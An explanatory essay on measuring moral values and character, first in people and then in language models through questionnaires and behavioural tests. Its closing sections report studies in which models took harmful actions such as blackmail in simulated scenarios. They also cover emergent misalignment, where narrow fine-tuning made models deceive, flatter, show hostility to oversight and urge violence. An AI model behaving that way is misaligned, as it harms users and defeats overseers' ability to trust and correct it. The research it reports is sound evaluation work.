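Some researchers measure how far people agree with a particular ethical theory. For years, they studied utilitarian thinking mainly with dilemmas such as whether to push a man in front of a runaway trolley to save five others. They classed people who would push him as more utilitarian. But utilitarians also believe in helping strangers as much as friends, even when this requires great personal sacrifice, and someone could be willing to push the man without believing this.

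Guy Kahane and colleagues (2018) developed the nine-item Oxford Utilitarianism Scale. Five items measure impartial beneficence, for example whether people should feel obliged to give a kidney to someone who needs one. The other four measure acceptance of instrumental harm, for example whether it is right to torture an innocent person if this would prevent a bomb from killing hundreds.

In the general population, impartial beneficence and acceptance of instrumental harm were nearly independent. People high on impartial beneficence had more empathic concern and identified more with humanity as a whole. Those who accepted instrumental harm were lower on both and scored higher on psychopathy. Among moral philosophers, the two parts were closely associated, presumably because philosophers tend to accept or reject utilitarianism as a whole.

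A single utilitarianism score would be misleading for most people. If beneficence and harm count equally, someone who averages 7 out of 7 on beneficence and 1 on harm would get the same overall score, 4, as someone with the reverse pattern. The first person might donate a kidney and refuse to hurt anyone, while the second would sacrifice others but give up nothing of their own. Sun and Schwitzgebel mention embodying utilitarian values as one possible fixed standard for scoring moral character. A researcher who chose this standard would have to report the two parts separately or explain why these two people are equally moral.

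The scale also needs evidence of measurement invariance before researchers can use translated versions to rank countries by their support for utilitarianism.

### Values and traits

The same word can name a value and a trait. Schwartz points out that people who value creativity are not necessarily creative, and that someone can conform without thinking conformity is important.

Laura Parks-Leduc, Gilad Feldman and Anat Bardi (2015) combined 60 studies to estimate how strongly Schwartz's values correlate with the Big Five personality traits. The strongest correlation was between benevolence and Agreeableness (.61 after correction for measurement error). Agreeableness also correlated at .39 with universalism and −.42 with power. Most of the other correlations were smaller, and traits that mainly concern emotion, such as anxiety, had little connection with values.

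A correlation of .61 between valuing benevolence and being agreeable is large for personality research. But if both scores followed bell curves, about 29% of people who value benevolence more than average would still be less agreeable than average. The real overlap between values and conduct is probably smaller, because people usually described their own values and traits, and someone who wants to seem kind can exaggerate both. The traits were also broad, so the results don't show how closely valuing honesty goes with being honest.

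Parks-Leduc and colleagues recommend controlling for how people use the rating scale when relating values to traits. Otherwise, someone who rates every value highly could seem to value benevolence more than someone who puts it above all other values.

Values sometimes predict behaviour better than traits do. In a study of 2,849 adults from the Rome region, values explained almost three times as much of the variation in voting in the 2001 election as the Big Five did. People who prioritised universalism tended to vote for the centre-left, and those who prioritised security tended to vote for the centre-right. Values are understandably useful for predicting votes, because parties offer voters a choice between goals. Everyday moral behaviour, such as returning a lost wallet or sharing out night shifts, also depends on habits, temptation and noticing that anything is at stake. *Why Are General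 Moral Values Poor Predictors of Concrete Moral Behavior* concludes from studies using the moral foundations and cooperation questionnaires that such general values predict everyday moral behaviour poorly.

### The conduct of ethics professors

Comparing the behaviour of ethics professors with that of their colleagues is one way to test whether caring and thinking about moral principles is enough to make people act on them. In *The Moral Behavior of Ethics Professors*, Eric Schwitzgebel and Joshua Rust (2014) surveyed 198 ethicists, 208 other philosophers and 167 professors from other departments in the United States. The professors gave their moral opinions on matters such as voting, eating meat, giving to charity, donating blood and answering students' emails, and also reported what they did themselves. The researchers checked some of this behaviour directly, for example by looking at voting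 records and sending the professors emails that seemed to come from students.

The contrast was clearest for eating meat. About 60% of ethicists rated regularly eating the meat of mammals as morally bad, compared with 45% of other philosophers and 19% of professors in other fields. But 37% of ethicists said they had eaten such meat at their last evening meal, a share not reliably different from those in the other groups. Ethicists also had stricter opinions about giving to charity. They did not behave clearly better than both other groups on any of the issues.

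The figures for meat do not show that ethicists are hypocrites. The 60% who condemned eating meat and the 37% who had eaten it that evening add up to less than 100%, so the two groups may not have overlapped. Schwitzgebel and Rust also compared each professor's opinions with that professor's own conduct. Of the three groups, ethicists showed the strongest connection between opinion and behaviour on voting but the weakest on charity.

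Philipp Schönegger and Johannes Wagner (2019) repeated the study with 417 professors in German-speaking countries. Ethicists again behaved no better on most issues. The exception was eating meat, which they condemned more strongly and reported doing less.

These studies compare existing groups, so they cannot rule out that studying ethics makes people better. Perhaps people who find it hard to behave well are more likely to take up the subject. Schwitzgebel has suggested that most people aim to be about as good as those around them, rather than good by an absolute standard. This would explain how someone can become convinced that eating meat is wrong and still eat it as often as their colleagues do.

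### Moral identity

Perhaps people act on their values only when being moral is an important part of how they see themselves. Psychologists call this importance moral identity. (Pringle and colleagues used the same term for what is distinctive about people's ratings of their own morality.) The most common measure is the Self-Importance of Moral Identity Scale, which Karl Aquino and Americus Reed published in 2002. Respondents imagine a person who is caring, compassionate, fair, friendly, generous, helpful, hardworking, honest and kind, then answer ten questions about what having these traits means to them.

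Five questions measure internalisation, or how important having the traits is to the respondent. The other five measure symbolisation, or how far the respondent's activities, such as belonging to certain organisations, show these traits to other people. Paruzel-Czachura and Blukacz (2021), in *How relevant for you is to be a moral person?*, note that in the original studies both predicted self-reported volunteering, but only internalisation predicted actual donations. This could be because some people report good deeds mainly to look good.

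Paruzel-Czachura and Blukacz tested a Polish version in four samples totalling 2,892 people. It had the expected two parts, internalisation and symbolisation, with reliabilities between .71 and .81. In every sample, the average score was about 4 out of 5 for internalisation and about 3 for symbolisation. Because most people scored near the top for internalisation, those questions do not distinguish well between people who strongly want to be moral and people who want it even more.

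The researchers also asked whether participants would donate some of a small sum. In a student sample, 29% said they would give some of it to prevent illegal downloading, while 88% of a more representative sample said they would give to organisations protecting people from COVID-19. Average internalisation was nearly the same in both samples (4.03 and 4.11). The samples and the sums differed, but the cause probably mattered too, since people who care equally about being generous can disagree about what deserves their money.

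Steven Hertz and Tobias Krettenauer (2016) combined 111 studies of moral identity and moral behaviour and found an average correlation of .22 (95% confidence interval .19 to .25). The correlation was similar for helping others, avoiding antisocial acts and behaving ethically. It was larger in studies that relied entirely on self-reports, so the correlation with observed behaviour is probably below .22.

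Moral identity's correlation of .22 with moral behaviour means that it accounts for about 5% of the variation in that behaviour. Hertz and Krettenauer concluded that moral identity strengthens people's readiness to act morally, but predicts moral action no better than other psychological constructs. Many of the studies measured only one kind of behaviour, so the correlation might be higher if conduct were measured across many kinds.

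### Why acting on one's values is not the same as acting well

Even a questionnaire that perfectly predicted whether people act on their values would not show who acts well, because that depends on what their values are. A person who puts power first and manipulates colleagues to get it is acting on his values. Ruth's rota may also fit her values, but that would not change its effect on the night staff.

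People can also become more consistent by expecting less of themselves. A professor who thinks she should give 10% of her income to charity but gives 5% falls short of her own standard, while a colleague who gives 1% and thinks nobody has to give anything does not. A measure of consistency would rate the colleague higher, although the professor gives five times as large a share. If the professor decided that 5% was enough, her consistency score would improve even though she gave no more than before.

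A weak correlation between values and conduct is not always bad, and we should hope for one among people with cruel principles. In the cooperation game, students who put benevolence first cooperated more, but this counts as better behavior only if we agree that they should have cooperated.

The philosopher Jonathan Bennett (1974) discussed the opposite case, in which someone acts well against his own values. In Mark Twain's novel, Huckleberry Finn helps Jim escape from slavery while believing this is wrong, because he has grown up thinking of Jim as someone else's property. He decides to turn Jim in, but when he meets two men looking for runaway slaves, he lies to protect Jim and then feels guilty. A questionnaire about Huck's principles would have predicted that he would give Jim up, and a scale of his sympathy for Jim would probably have predicted his behavior better.

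## Giving human moral questionnaires to language models

Researchers now give many of the same questionnaires to language models, the programs behind chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude. A language model calculates how likely each possible word or part of a word is to come next in a text. It writes by repeatedly choosing one of these and adding it to the text. Developers first train it on an enormous amount of text (pre-training), then train it further to follow instructions and reply as a helpful assistant (post-training).

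Most models will rate their agreement with a moral statement, and the resulting scores look just like a person's. To interpret them the same way, a researcher has to assume that the ratings depend on what the statements mean, that the model is not just repeating what it learned about the questionnaire, and that there is one stable respondent whose conduct the scores reflect.

### From an item to a score

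Jung, Lutz and colleagues (2025), in *Do Psychometric Tests Work for Large Language Models?*, followed the usual procedure with 17 models. They gave the models each item in a separate prompt, with the questionnaire's original instructions and the answer options, so a model could not adjust its later answers to fit its earlier ones, as a person might. They extracted the number of the chosen option from each reply and averaged these numbers as they would for a person.

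A model can answer the same prompt differently each time because its choice of words is partly random. Suppose it rates an item 4 with probability .7 and 5 with probability .3. Over many repetitions, its ratings would average 4.3, with a standard deviation of √(.7 × .3), or about .46. Researchers can reduce this randomness by lowering a setting called temperature. At a temperature near zero, the model would answer 4 almost every time, so it would look much more reliable even though its training had not changed.

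Models also sometimes refuse to answer, or reply that an item does not apply to them. Shao, Tao and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring Behavioural Signatures of Large Language Models through Psychometric Profiling*, gave nine models seven questionnaires in Chinese and English, and tried each item up to five times to get a valid rating. They still had no valid rating for 13% of the items. This share ranged from 2% for Gemini-2.5-Flash-Lite to 38% for DeepSeek-V3.2, and was 27% for items about loyalty. Two models' loyalty scores may therefore be based on different items.

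### Whether the content of an item matters

Some people tend to agree with whatever a questionnaire says, and this problem may be much worse in language models. Suppose a model answers 4 out of 5 to all ten items of an honesty scale. If agreement indicates honesty on every item, the model's average score is 4. If agreement indicates dishonesty on five of the items, researchers reverse those answers, turning each 4 into a 2, and the average falls to 3. The model's apparent honesty would then depend on how the scale's developers worded the items.

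Meyer, Garcia and Wulff (2026), in *Apparent Psychological Profiles of Large Language Models are Largely a Measurement Artifact*, compared 56 models with large human samples to find out how much such response bias matters. In their statistical model, each respondent has a trait level θ and a bias b towards one end of the scale, whose midpoint is m. The respondent's average answer is θ + b on items that indicate a high level of the trait and, before any reversal, 2m − θ + b on items that indicate a low level. Across respondents, the covariance of the two averages is the variance of b minus the variance of θ. The averages should therefore correlate negatively if respondents differ mainly in the trait, and positively if they differ mainly in bias.

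On a 300-item Big Five inventory, these correlations were between −.69 and −.82 for 20,993 people, but between +.61 and +.81 for the models. Response bias accounted for 9% to 16% of the variance among people and 81% to 90% among models.

The problem is probably smaller in the most capable models. Most of the 56 models tested were openly available, some were very small, and five gave the same answer to every item. The ten proprietary models were less biased, though still more biased than people. The study also covered only personality and attitudes to risk, not morality. But *Probable but Not Valid* (2026), which tested newer models as substitutes for survey respondents, found that every model distinguished positively from negatively worded items less sharply than people did. For most models, this looked more like a failure to handle negative wording than a general tendency to agree.

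Even the order of the answer options can change a model's answers. When Jung and colleagues listed the options on a sexism questionnaire from "strongly agree" to "strongly disagree" instead of the reverse, one small model, Qwen 2.5 7B, gave the same answer to only 19% of the items.

The Moral Foundations Questionnaire has no reversed items to reveal a bias towards high numbers. A model with this bias would score high on all five foundations, and a researcher might mistake this for strong moral commitment. However, a bias that affects every item equally cannot explain why a model rates some foundations above others. Most of the models Shao and colleagues tested rated fairness and care above loyalty, authority and purity. One model's ranking of the foundations is therefore better evidence than a comparison of two models' scores on the same foundation.

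### Questionnaires in the training data

Well-known questionnaires are on the internet, along with their scoring instructions and many articles about typical results, so models have probably encountered them in training. Researchers call this contamination. *Quantifying Data Contamination in Psychometric Evaluations of LLMs* (Han, Song and colleagues, 2025) tested for it in 21 models using four questionnaires, including the Moral Foundations Questionnaire and Schwartz's Portrait Values Questionnaire. The study asked the models to reconstruct items, fill in missing key words, identify what each item measures, and choose answers that would produce a given score.

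| Task | Average of 21 models | GPT-5 | Baseline |
|---|---|---|---|
| Similarity of reconstructed items to the real ones (1 = identical) | .31 | .56 | .32 for a short definition of the trait or value |
| Key words filled in correctly | 39% | 79% | None available |
| Matching items to what they measure (1 = perfect) | .94 | 1.00 | .20 for guessing among five traits |
| Average error, in points, when aiming for a score | 0.45 | 0.10 | 1.73 to 2.17 for random answers |

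Han and colleagues consider this strong evidence of contamination, but only some of it is. On average, the models' reconstructions were no closer to the real items than a one-line definition of the trait was. Working out what an item measures also doesn't require having seen the questionnaire, since most people could guess that an item about being talkative concerns extraversion. GPT-5's success with the missing words is stronger evidence, because general knowledge of psychology would not usually supply the exact word.

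A model that can aim for a score when asked may not do so otherwise. Job applicants can also make themselves look better on the HEXACO inventory, but their answers still contain useful information. Jung and colleagues tested whether models relied on memorised wording by rephrasing every item. Most models answered the two versions about as consistently as 150 American participants did, so their scores don't seem to depend on remembering particular sentences. But a model could still recognise what a rephrased item is about and answer as its developers would like an assistant to.

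### Scores under different personas

Developers and users can tell a model to play a character, or persona. Costa, Alves and Vicente (2025), in *Moral Susceptibility and Robustness under Persona Role-Play in Large Language Models*, had 15 models answer the Moral Foundations Questionnaire as each of 100 personas. They asked each question ten times per persona at a low temperature, for a total of 30,000 requests per model.

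The researchers calculated two quantities from the answers, which ranged from 0 to 5. Moral robustness measures how consistent the answers are within a persona. They took the standard deviation of each persona's repeated answers to each question, averaged it over all questions and personas, and divided 1 by the result. Moral susceptibility measures how much the answers vary between personas. They calculated the standard deviation of the 100 personas' average answers to each question, then averaged this over the 30 questions.

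Robustness ranged from about 3.3, which means that a model's repeated answers typically varied by 0.3 points, to about 108 for Claude Sonnet 4.5, whose answers typically varied by less than 0.01 points. Models from the same developer had similar robustness, and Costa and colleagues suggest that post-training is responsible. This is plausible, but they did not compare models before and after post-training.

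The name "moral robustness" could easily mislead, because the term refers to how exactly a model repeats its answers while playing one persona, not how well its moral answers resist a change of persona. All 15 models had a susceptibility between about 0.66 and 1.04 points, so changing the persona shifted even Claude Sonnet 4.5's answers at least 70 times as much as repeating the question did. Robustness and susceptibility were almost uncorrelated across the models (−.03).

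In *The Ethics Engine* (2025), Van Clief and Kyritsopoulos argue that researchers should treat this variation as information about a model rather than as error. They note that people also present themselves differently to different audiences, and propose reporting the range of scores a model can produce. This range is useful because it shows how far a user could shift the model's answers. But a model given a persona prompt is answering as someone else, which is more than adjusting to a new audience. If an actor filled in a questionnaire as Macbeth, the answers would mostly show how the actor understands Macbeth.

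*MindShift* (2025) reports a more favourable result of the same kind. The researchers gave models descriptions of people with particular psychological tendencies, then had the models complete the MMPI, a widely used clinical personality inventory. In large models, the scores moved in the expected direction at least 95% of the time. This is good evidence that these models understand the items and can answer in character, but it does not show which tendencies a model has when nobody assigns it a character.

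### What counts as the individual

When a language model fills in a questionnaire, it is less clear who the respondent is than when Ruth does. The respondent could be the product that people know by name, a checkpoint (one saved version of the trained program) or a checkpoint playing a particular persona. Jung and colleagues treat each model as one individual, but note that researchers could also treat it as a population and use personas to create its members.

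A product name is too broad a label for questionnaire results, because versions that share a name can score differently. Shao and colleagues found clearly different profiles for two versions of Gemini 2.5, but nearly the same profile for two versions of Claude. The models also tended to score higher on purity, loyalty and authority in Chinese than in English.

For a claim about a system that people use, the most sensible thing to count as one individual is probably a particular checkpoint with its standing instructions, language and settings. If the developer changes any of these, researchers have to test whether the old scores still apply. Repeating the questionnaire a thousand times would measure this individual more precisely, but would not provide a sample of a thousand individuals.

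On this definition, there is good evidence that models answer in stable and distinctive ways. Shao and colleagues trained a statistical classifier on most of their data, then tested whether it could identify which of the nine models had produced a set of answers it had not seen. It chose the correct model up to about 84% of the time, compared with 11% for guessing. When trained on one language and tested on the other, it was still correct in up to 73% or 78% of cases, depending on which language it was trained on.

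However, a recognisable profile need not be a moral one. A model that answered 4 to every item would give perfectly repeatable answers and be easy to identify. In the same study, the classifier identified models with 67% to 78% accuracy just from which items they left unanswered. Shao and colleagues accordingly call the profiles "behavioural signatures" and say that researchers still need to test whether they predict conduct.

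### Why human factors may not appear in models

Even if honesty and compassion share a factor across people, Ruth may not be more honest on days when she feels more compassionate. The two also may not vary together within a language model or between models.

The usual procedure cannot reveal a factor within one checkpoint. If each item has its own prompt and the prompts stay the same, the model's answers are sampled independently, so the expected correlation between any two items across repetitions is zero, whatever the model is like.

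Differences between models come from their training data, their size and their developers' decisions, rather than from genes, upbringing and experience as in people. If all developers train their models to give the same answers about honesty, honesty scores will hardly vary between models and cannot contribute to a factor. The factors that appear will reflect what the developers did differently.

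Plisiecki, Siudaj and colleagues (2026), in *The Shared Latent Structure of LLM Psychometric Responses*, gave 45 questionnaires to 50 models and summarised each questionnaire with one score. A single dimension accounted for 47.1% of the variance in these scores. It correlated at about .95 with an empathy questionnaire and .93 with the HEXACO inventory, ignoring the signs, which are arbitrary here. A researcher who expected models to resemble people might interpret this dimension as a general factor of personality, or even of morality.

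The content of the items suggests that models at one end of the dimension were more willing to agree with statements about inner experience, such as feelings and bodily sensations, and less inclined to give socially desirable answers. This is only a partial explanation, because human ratings of six item properties, including reference to inner experience and social desirability, explained 22.1% of the variation in how closely items were related to the dimension.

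Training a language model to deny having feelings can affect its scores on moral scales. For example, such a model would disagree with the revised Moral Foundations Questionnaire's care items about feelings, which would lower its care score even if it always advised people to help others.

### Human structure inside the models

Factors like those found in people can appear when one model answers as many different people. In *Tracing Psychometric Inference in Large Language Models*, Hsu, Chou and Chen (2026) used questionnaire answers from 272 Taiwanese students and 14 versions of two open models, Llama 3 and Qwen 2.5. They showed a model one student's answers to one questionnaire, on a topic such as empathy or loneliness, and had it predict that student's answers to six others.

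The larger models reproduced the pattern of correlations among the students' scores but exaggerated it. Hsu and colleagues measured this with a regression slope, where a slope of 1 would mean that the predicted correlations increase by the same amount as the human ones. Even after correcting the human figures for measurement error, they found slopes between 1.19 and 1.39 for these models. A study that used such personas in place of people could therefore find a stronger common factor than exists.

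Hsu and colleagues also examined the models' activations, which are the numbers a model computes while processing text. For each of 16 scales, they subtracted the low scorers' average activations from the high scorers'. In the largest instruction-trained model, scales with similar differences tended to correlate in the human data (r = .66). In versions without instruction training, the correlation never exceeded .14.

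This is evidence in favour of psychometric methods, since it suggests that some models represent relationships between psychological traits internally instead of only imitating them in their answers. But the researchers did not show that the models use these representations to answer the questionnaires. When they altered the activations, one experiment produced changes that matched the human pattern, and another did not clearly match it. In any case, the traits belong to the students, and a model may represent them without having them, just as a novelist may know that lonely people tend to be less satisfied with life without being lonely.

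### Scores and behaviour in matched tasks

Jung and colleagues tested whether models' scores predict what they do, by pairing each of three questionnaires with an ordinary task.

| Questionnaire | Task | What the researchers measured |
|---|---|---|
| Sexism | Writing reference letters for men and women | Differences in gender-stereotyped words |
| Racism | Recommending neighbourhoods to people who differ only in race | Whether white users got better-off areas |
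| Moral foundations | Advising people on everyday dilemmas | Whether the advice supported each foundation |

Scores on the questionnaires correlated with one another much as they do in people. For example, sexism correlated at .47 with racism. But none of the scores predicted behaviour well. Their correlations with the matched tasks were negative for sexism and racism, and at best weakly positive for the others. Gemini 2.5 Flash, for instance, scored low on sexism but wrote letters for women that emphasised their warmth and generosity, which can count against a candidate for a managerial job.

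Post-training could explain this mismatch. An openly sexist statement resembles the content that developers train models to reject, while a request for a reference letter does not. A model could therefore learn to disagree with such statements without learning to write fairer letters.

The study provides limited evidence because it tested few models and used only one task per questionnaire. With 17 models, a correlation has to be about .48 to pass the usual significance test, so even the .47 between sexism and racism falls just short. General moral values also predict everyday behaviour poorly in people. Still, an employer who chose the model with the lowest sexism score to write reference letters would have no good reason to expect fairer letters.

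### Stated values and chosen actions

Other researchers have compared the values models state with the actions they choose in hypothetical situations. For *Knowing But Not Doing*, Huang, Qin and colleagues (2026) collected 3,000 requests for advice from Reddit and used two models to write possible actions, each expressing one of Schwartz's ten values. Ten models and 47 Americans then chose among four actions at a time and completed the 40-item Portrait Values Questionnaire.

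The correlation between stated priorities and choices was .32 for the models and .41 for the people. Both figures are rough because each is based on only ten values. Misunderstanding the values cannot explain much of the gap, because the four models tested on this picked the action that expressed a named value 88.7% of the time.

The models' choices were nearly identical, with correlations of .99 or more between every pair of models, whereas correlations between individual people ranged from −.79 to .98. Some of this difference is due to chance, because each person answered about 107 questions, while most models answered 15,000 questions several times each. But if the models really make almost the same choices, there is very little variation between them for a questionnaire to predict.

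The size of the gap also depends on how researchers ask the questions. In *Mind the Gap*, Mahajan, Kendiukhov and colleagues (2026) had 24 models compare 16 values, such as truthfulness and privacy, two at a time, and then choose actions in 3,000 dilemmas. When the models had to pick a side in both tasks, the agreement between the value rankings from the two tasks varied greatly from model to model. Agreement rose markedly when the models could also answer "depends" or "equal preference" in the comparisons. For one large Llama model, the correlation went from about .2 to about .7.

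This is some of the best evidence that models' stated values are informative. It suggests that forced comparisons mix firm priorities with arbitrary ones, and that the firm ones predict choices. However, the models gave neutral answers to at least 48% of the comparisons, so the rankings used only the rest. When models could also give neutral answers to the dilemmas, many did so most of the time, and the correlation fell to around zero or below. A forced choice may therefore be a poor guide to what a model does when it has other options.

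Researchers can also ask a model directly how it would behave. Blandfort and Pawar (2026), in *Strangers to Themselves*, did this for nine tests of behaviour, including one that measures how often a model gives up a correct answer when a user disagrees. They correlated the model's predicted rates with its actual rates across conditions, such as different school subjects.

| Source of the prediction | Description of the situation only | Exact test questions shown |
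|---|---|---|
| The model, about itself | .04 | .24 |
| The model, about AI systems in general | .16 | .28 |
| Other models, about themselves | .10 | .35 |

A model's statements about itself were therefore no better than its statements about AI systems in general. They were also more flattering, because models predicted less harmful behaviour when asked about themselves.

People's self-reports are biased too, but they draw on information that nobody else has. A model normally has no record of its other conversations. Even when Blandfort and Pawar showed models their own past results, a separate model that saw the same results made better predictions (.28, compared with .19). These results provide little evidence that models have private information about their own behaviour.

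### Stated values, traits or neither

Some of these results do concern stated values. If a particular checkpoint repeatedly rates fairness above purity, even when researchers rephrase the items and reorder the options, they can report this as a stated value under those conditions. They would need a further argument to claim that the model holds the value as a person does. The rankings that Mahajan and colleagues obtained by allowing neutral answers also concern stated values, and they also predict at least some choices.

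None of the studies shows that a model has a moral trait. That would require evidence that the model behaves similarly across situations, and the questionnaires that Jung and colleagues tested did not predict behaviour even in one matched task. Their results do not show that models lack moral traits either, since a model could behave consistently in ways that human questionnaires fail to measure. Testing behaviour directly would be a better way to find out whether models have such traits.

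The remaining results are about things other than values and traits. Han and colleagues measured what models have learned about questionnaires, and Hsu and colleagues measured what models have learned about people. The persona studies mostly measured how models portray characters. Response bias is a habit in how a model uses rating scales, but on a scale called "care" or "fairness" it can easily be mistaken for a moral difference between two models.

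## What behavioural tests can show about an AI system's character

A behavioural test gives a language model a task and records what the model does. Suppose Ruth's hospital is considering a language-model assistant that would update the pharmacy's stock records and report its own mistakes. In one test, the assistant enters the wrong quantity of a drug and reports the error. The hospital could draw four conclusions from this result, and the broader ones need much more evidence.

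| Claim | Evidence it needs |
|---|---|
| The assistant behaved honestly in this test | A record of what it did, to compare with its report |
| It is honest when it reports stock errors | Many varied stock errors, including some that nobody else would notice, and grounds for thinking it behaves the same outside tests |
| It is honest | The same evidence for many kinds of task and for long conversations, and a stated definition of honesty |
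| It has good character | Evidence about every trait that counts, and either weights for combining the traits or evidence that they share a cause |

The hospital can check the narrowest claim more easily for the assistant than for Ruth, because software can log everything the assistant does. The hospital still has to distinguish a lie from a mistake, such as a wrong report based on an incomplete log. Many tests also use another language model to score answers, and that model can misread them.

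Like questionnaire scores, all four claims apply only to one version of the assistant, with its standing instructions and settings.

### Why a thousand prompts may not be enough

As with Hartshorne and May's classroom tests, extra prompts of one kind cannot show how honest the assistant is in general.

Suppose the assistant's failure rate, the percentage of prompts to which it responds dishonestly, averages 10% across all kinds of situation and varies between kinds with a standard deviation of 20 points. This would happen, for example, if it failed half the time in a fifth of the kinds and never in the rest. If the hospital picks K kinds at random and divides N prompts equally among them, the typical error of the measured rate, in percentage points, is

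√(400/K + 500/N)

The 400 is the variance between kinds (20²). The 500 is the average variance of single prompts within a kind. In the example, that variance is 2,500 (50 × 50) in a fifth of the kinds and zero in the others.

| Kinds of situation | Prompts of each kind | Total prompts | Typical error (points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1,000 | 1,000 | 20.0 |
| 25 | 40 | 1,000 | 4.1 |
| 25 | 4,000 | 100,000 | 4.0 |
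| 100 | 10 | 1,000 | 2.1 |

If all thousand prompts were of a single kind, the hospital would measure a failure rate of about 0% or about 50%. Either figure would look precise because of the number of prompts, but the true average is 10%.

The formula assumes that the hospital picks kinds of situation at random. In practice, nobody has a complete list to pick from, so testers choose situations they have thought of. Even random selection would often miss rare problems. If the assistant lied in only one kind of situation in a hundred, a random selection of 25 would miss that kind about 78% of the time.

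Researchers at Anthropic, the developer of Claude, found that leading models sometimes took harmful actions in simulated scenarios involving blackmail, corporate espionage and murder. On its Alignment Science Blog, Anthropic reports substantial progress on the original blackmail tests, but says a broader search of simulated workplaces and other settings still found concerning behaviour. The researchers devise situations where a failure would plausibly do harm, then test models in them. These tests can disprove the claim that a model never behaves badly, but they cannot show how often it does so in ordinary use, because the researchers were searching for bad behaviour.

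### Training on one kind of bad behaviour

An honest assistant is more likely to be fair and caring only if moral traits correlate in models, as they do to some extent in people.

The most direct evidence comes from experiments on emergent misalignment, in which training on a narrow task makes a model behave badly in unrelated ones. Jan Betley and colleagues first reported the effect in 2025, after fine-tuning OpenAI's GPT-4o (training it further) on computer code with security flaws. *Not All Misalignment Is Alike* (Domingues, Akhtar and colleagues, 2026) says that the model then told users to electrocute themselves, suggested violence as a way to make quick cash and advocated the eradication of humanity, in response to prompts unrelated to programming. Psychologists have no comparable experiment, since they cannot train someone to be dishonest at work and see whether he becomes crueller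 at home.

Most later studies kept the original method, in which a language model scores answers to a few open questions to produce one overall rate of misalignment. Domingues and colleagues instead measured eight kinds of bad behaviour separately, using 3,202 test items. They fine-tuned eight openly available models on each of 13 datasets, which included insecure code, flattering answers and wrong advice about cars or careers. They left out test items on the same subjects as the training data, because a model that gives bad medical advice after training on bad medical advice has only learned what it was trained to do.

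They also fine-tuned each model on harmless control data. For 12 of the 13 datasets, the controls used the same prompts with good answers. For each behaviour, they calculated

shift = (rate after − rate before) / (1 − rate before)

A model that deceives on 60% of items before training and 80% afterwards has a shift of .20/.40 = .50, because its deception rate has risen halfway from 60% to the worst possible rate, 100%.

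| Behaviour | Average shift after harmful training | Average shift after control training |
|---|---|---|
| Deception | .429 | −.114 |
| Hallucination (stating false information) | .254 | .029 |
| Discrimination | .236 | −.007 |
| Hostility to human interests or oversight | .232 | .002 |
| Abusive content | .213 | −.001 |
| Dangerous content | .175 | −.016 |
| Sycophancy (agreeing with users to please them) | .127 | .000 |
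| Help with chemical, biological or nuclear weapons | .042 | −.021 |

All eight behaviours became more common on average after the harmful training, while the controls changed little or improved. This is good evidence that the bad answers, rather than fine-tuning itself, caused the change.

### Is there a general factor of bad behaviour?

A single dimension accounted for 77.5% of the variance in the shifts, and all eight behaviours contributed to it in the same direction. Deception and help with weapons fitted it least well. Psychologists would probably call this a general factor in a study of people.

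A less interesting explanation is that some models change more than others in response to any training, which would make all their behaviours shift together even without a shared moral disposition. Before this analysis, Domingues and colleagues removed the average differences between datasets, so what remained was how differently the models reacted to the same data. The models varied widely, with an average shift of .565 for Ministral-3-14B and .001 for Qwen3.8-27B. The fine-tuning method adjusts only some parts of a model, and the researchers suspect that it had little effect on Qwen3.8-27B because of that model's unusual design.

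The models' behaviour before the harmful training also gives little support to a general factor. The rates that Domingues and colleagues report for the eight original models give correlations of −.87 between deception and sycophancy and −.91 between deception and discrimination, so models that discriminated less tended to deceive more. Gemma-4-31B also deceived on 70% of the deception items but produced dangerous content on only 2.5% of the items testing for that. The correlations are very uncertain, because they come from eight models by four developers. The deception items also place the model in a scenario, so a high rate may partly reflect how readily it plays along. Still, a hospital that chose the least discriminatory of these models would have been wrong to expect it to be honest as well.

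The experiment has other limits. Each combination of model and dataset had only one training run. Language models scored the answers, and only one person checked a sample of their judgements. Ministral-3-14B lost 6.7 percentage points on tests of general ability, so some of its bad answers may have been incompetent rather than misaligned.

*Activation Steering for Aligned Open-ended Generation without Sacrificing Coherence* (2026) describes an experiment on honesty. Fine-tuning Llama-3.3-70B on risky financial data raised its rate of misaligned answers from 0% to 40.7%. Its score on MASK, the honesty benchmark that also supplied Domingues and colleagues' deception items, fell from 56.3% to 46.2%. The researchers then shifted the model's activations, as it answered, in a direction associated with honesty in the original model. Two versions of this method raised the honesty score to 79.4% and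 74.6%, but the rate of misaligned answers fell only to 24.2% and 20.8%. Honesty and the rest of the model's conduct were evidently connected, but raising the honesty score above its original level did not eliminate the misaligned answers.

In *What Shapes Emergent Misalignment?*, Zhang, Weckauff and colleagues (2026) likewise found that the effect was broad but uneven across test questions. The model's activations before fine-tuning could help predict its scores on particular questions afterwards, so the unevenness was not purely random. Researchers still disagree about why the effects of narrow training spread. Some think the training strengthens a villainous character that the model can already portray, which would be something like a common cause. Others attribute the spread to what the training data imply about the user's or author's intentions, or to the training process itself.

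### What a system card scores

Developers publish many of their behavioural results in system cards, the reports that accompany new models. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 4.8 deals separately with misuse, uncooperativeness, misleading users, worrying actions the model takes on its own initiative, and character traits. It also discusses factors that affect how far readers can rely on the assessment.

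Some of the scores come from an automated audit, in which one language model simulates users and tools and others rate the conversations. *Petri* describes the smaller public version of this audit, which covers 362 starting scenarios. Three models from different developers rate each conversation, and researchers average the ratings over conversations and raters. Models from different developers are less likely to share a bias, as are informants from different parts of a person's life.

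An average score can hide rare but severe failures. According to *Automated Behavioral Audit*, a summary of the results for Claude Mythos Preview, the model averaged about 1.4 for misaligned behaviour, 1.05 for cooperation with misuse and 1.03 for compliance with deception, where 1 is the best score and 10 the worst. An average of 1.03 could mean that 3% of conversations scored 2 and the rest scored 1. It could also mean that one conversation in 300 scored 10 and the rest scored 1, which would be more worrying if the model were used in a pharmacy.

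This procedure combines many ratings of one behaviour rather than combining different behaviours. Still, "misaligned behaviour" is much broader than "compliance with deception" and, in Sun and Schwitzgebel's terms, a more flexible measure.

Developers also give overall verdicts. Based on a behavioural audit, Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 5 calls it the company's most aligned model so far. Such a verdict doesn't require weighting the measures by importance if a model does at least as well as its predecessors on every one. Mythos Preview reportedly improved on nearly all of them. Claude Sonnet 5 did better than its predecessor on most measures but worse on a few, so whether it is better overall depends on how much those few matter.

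Judging how a system behaves is also different from judging how much risk it poses. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Sonnet 5 rates the model's alignment risk as very low, but higher than that of earlier Sonnet models, even though most of its behaviour scores improved. This is presumably because a more capable model can do more damage when it misbehaves. In the same way, a hospital might reasonably worry more about a fairly honest chief pharmacist than about a less honest trainee.

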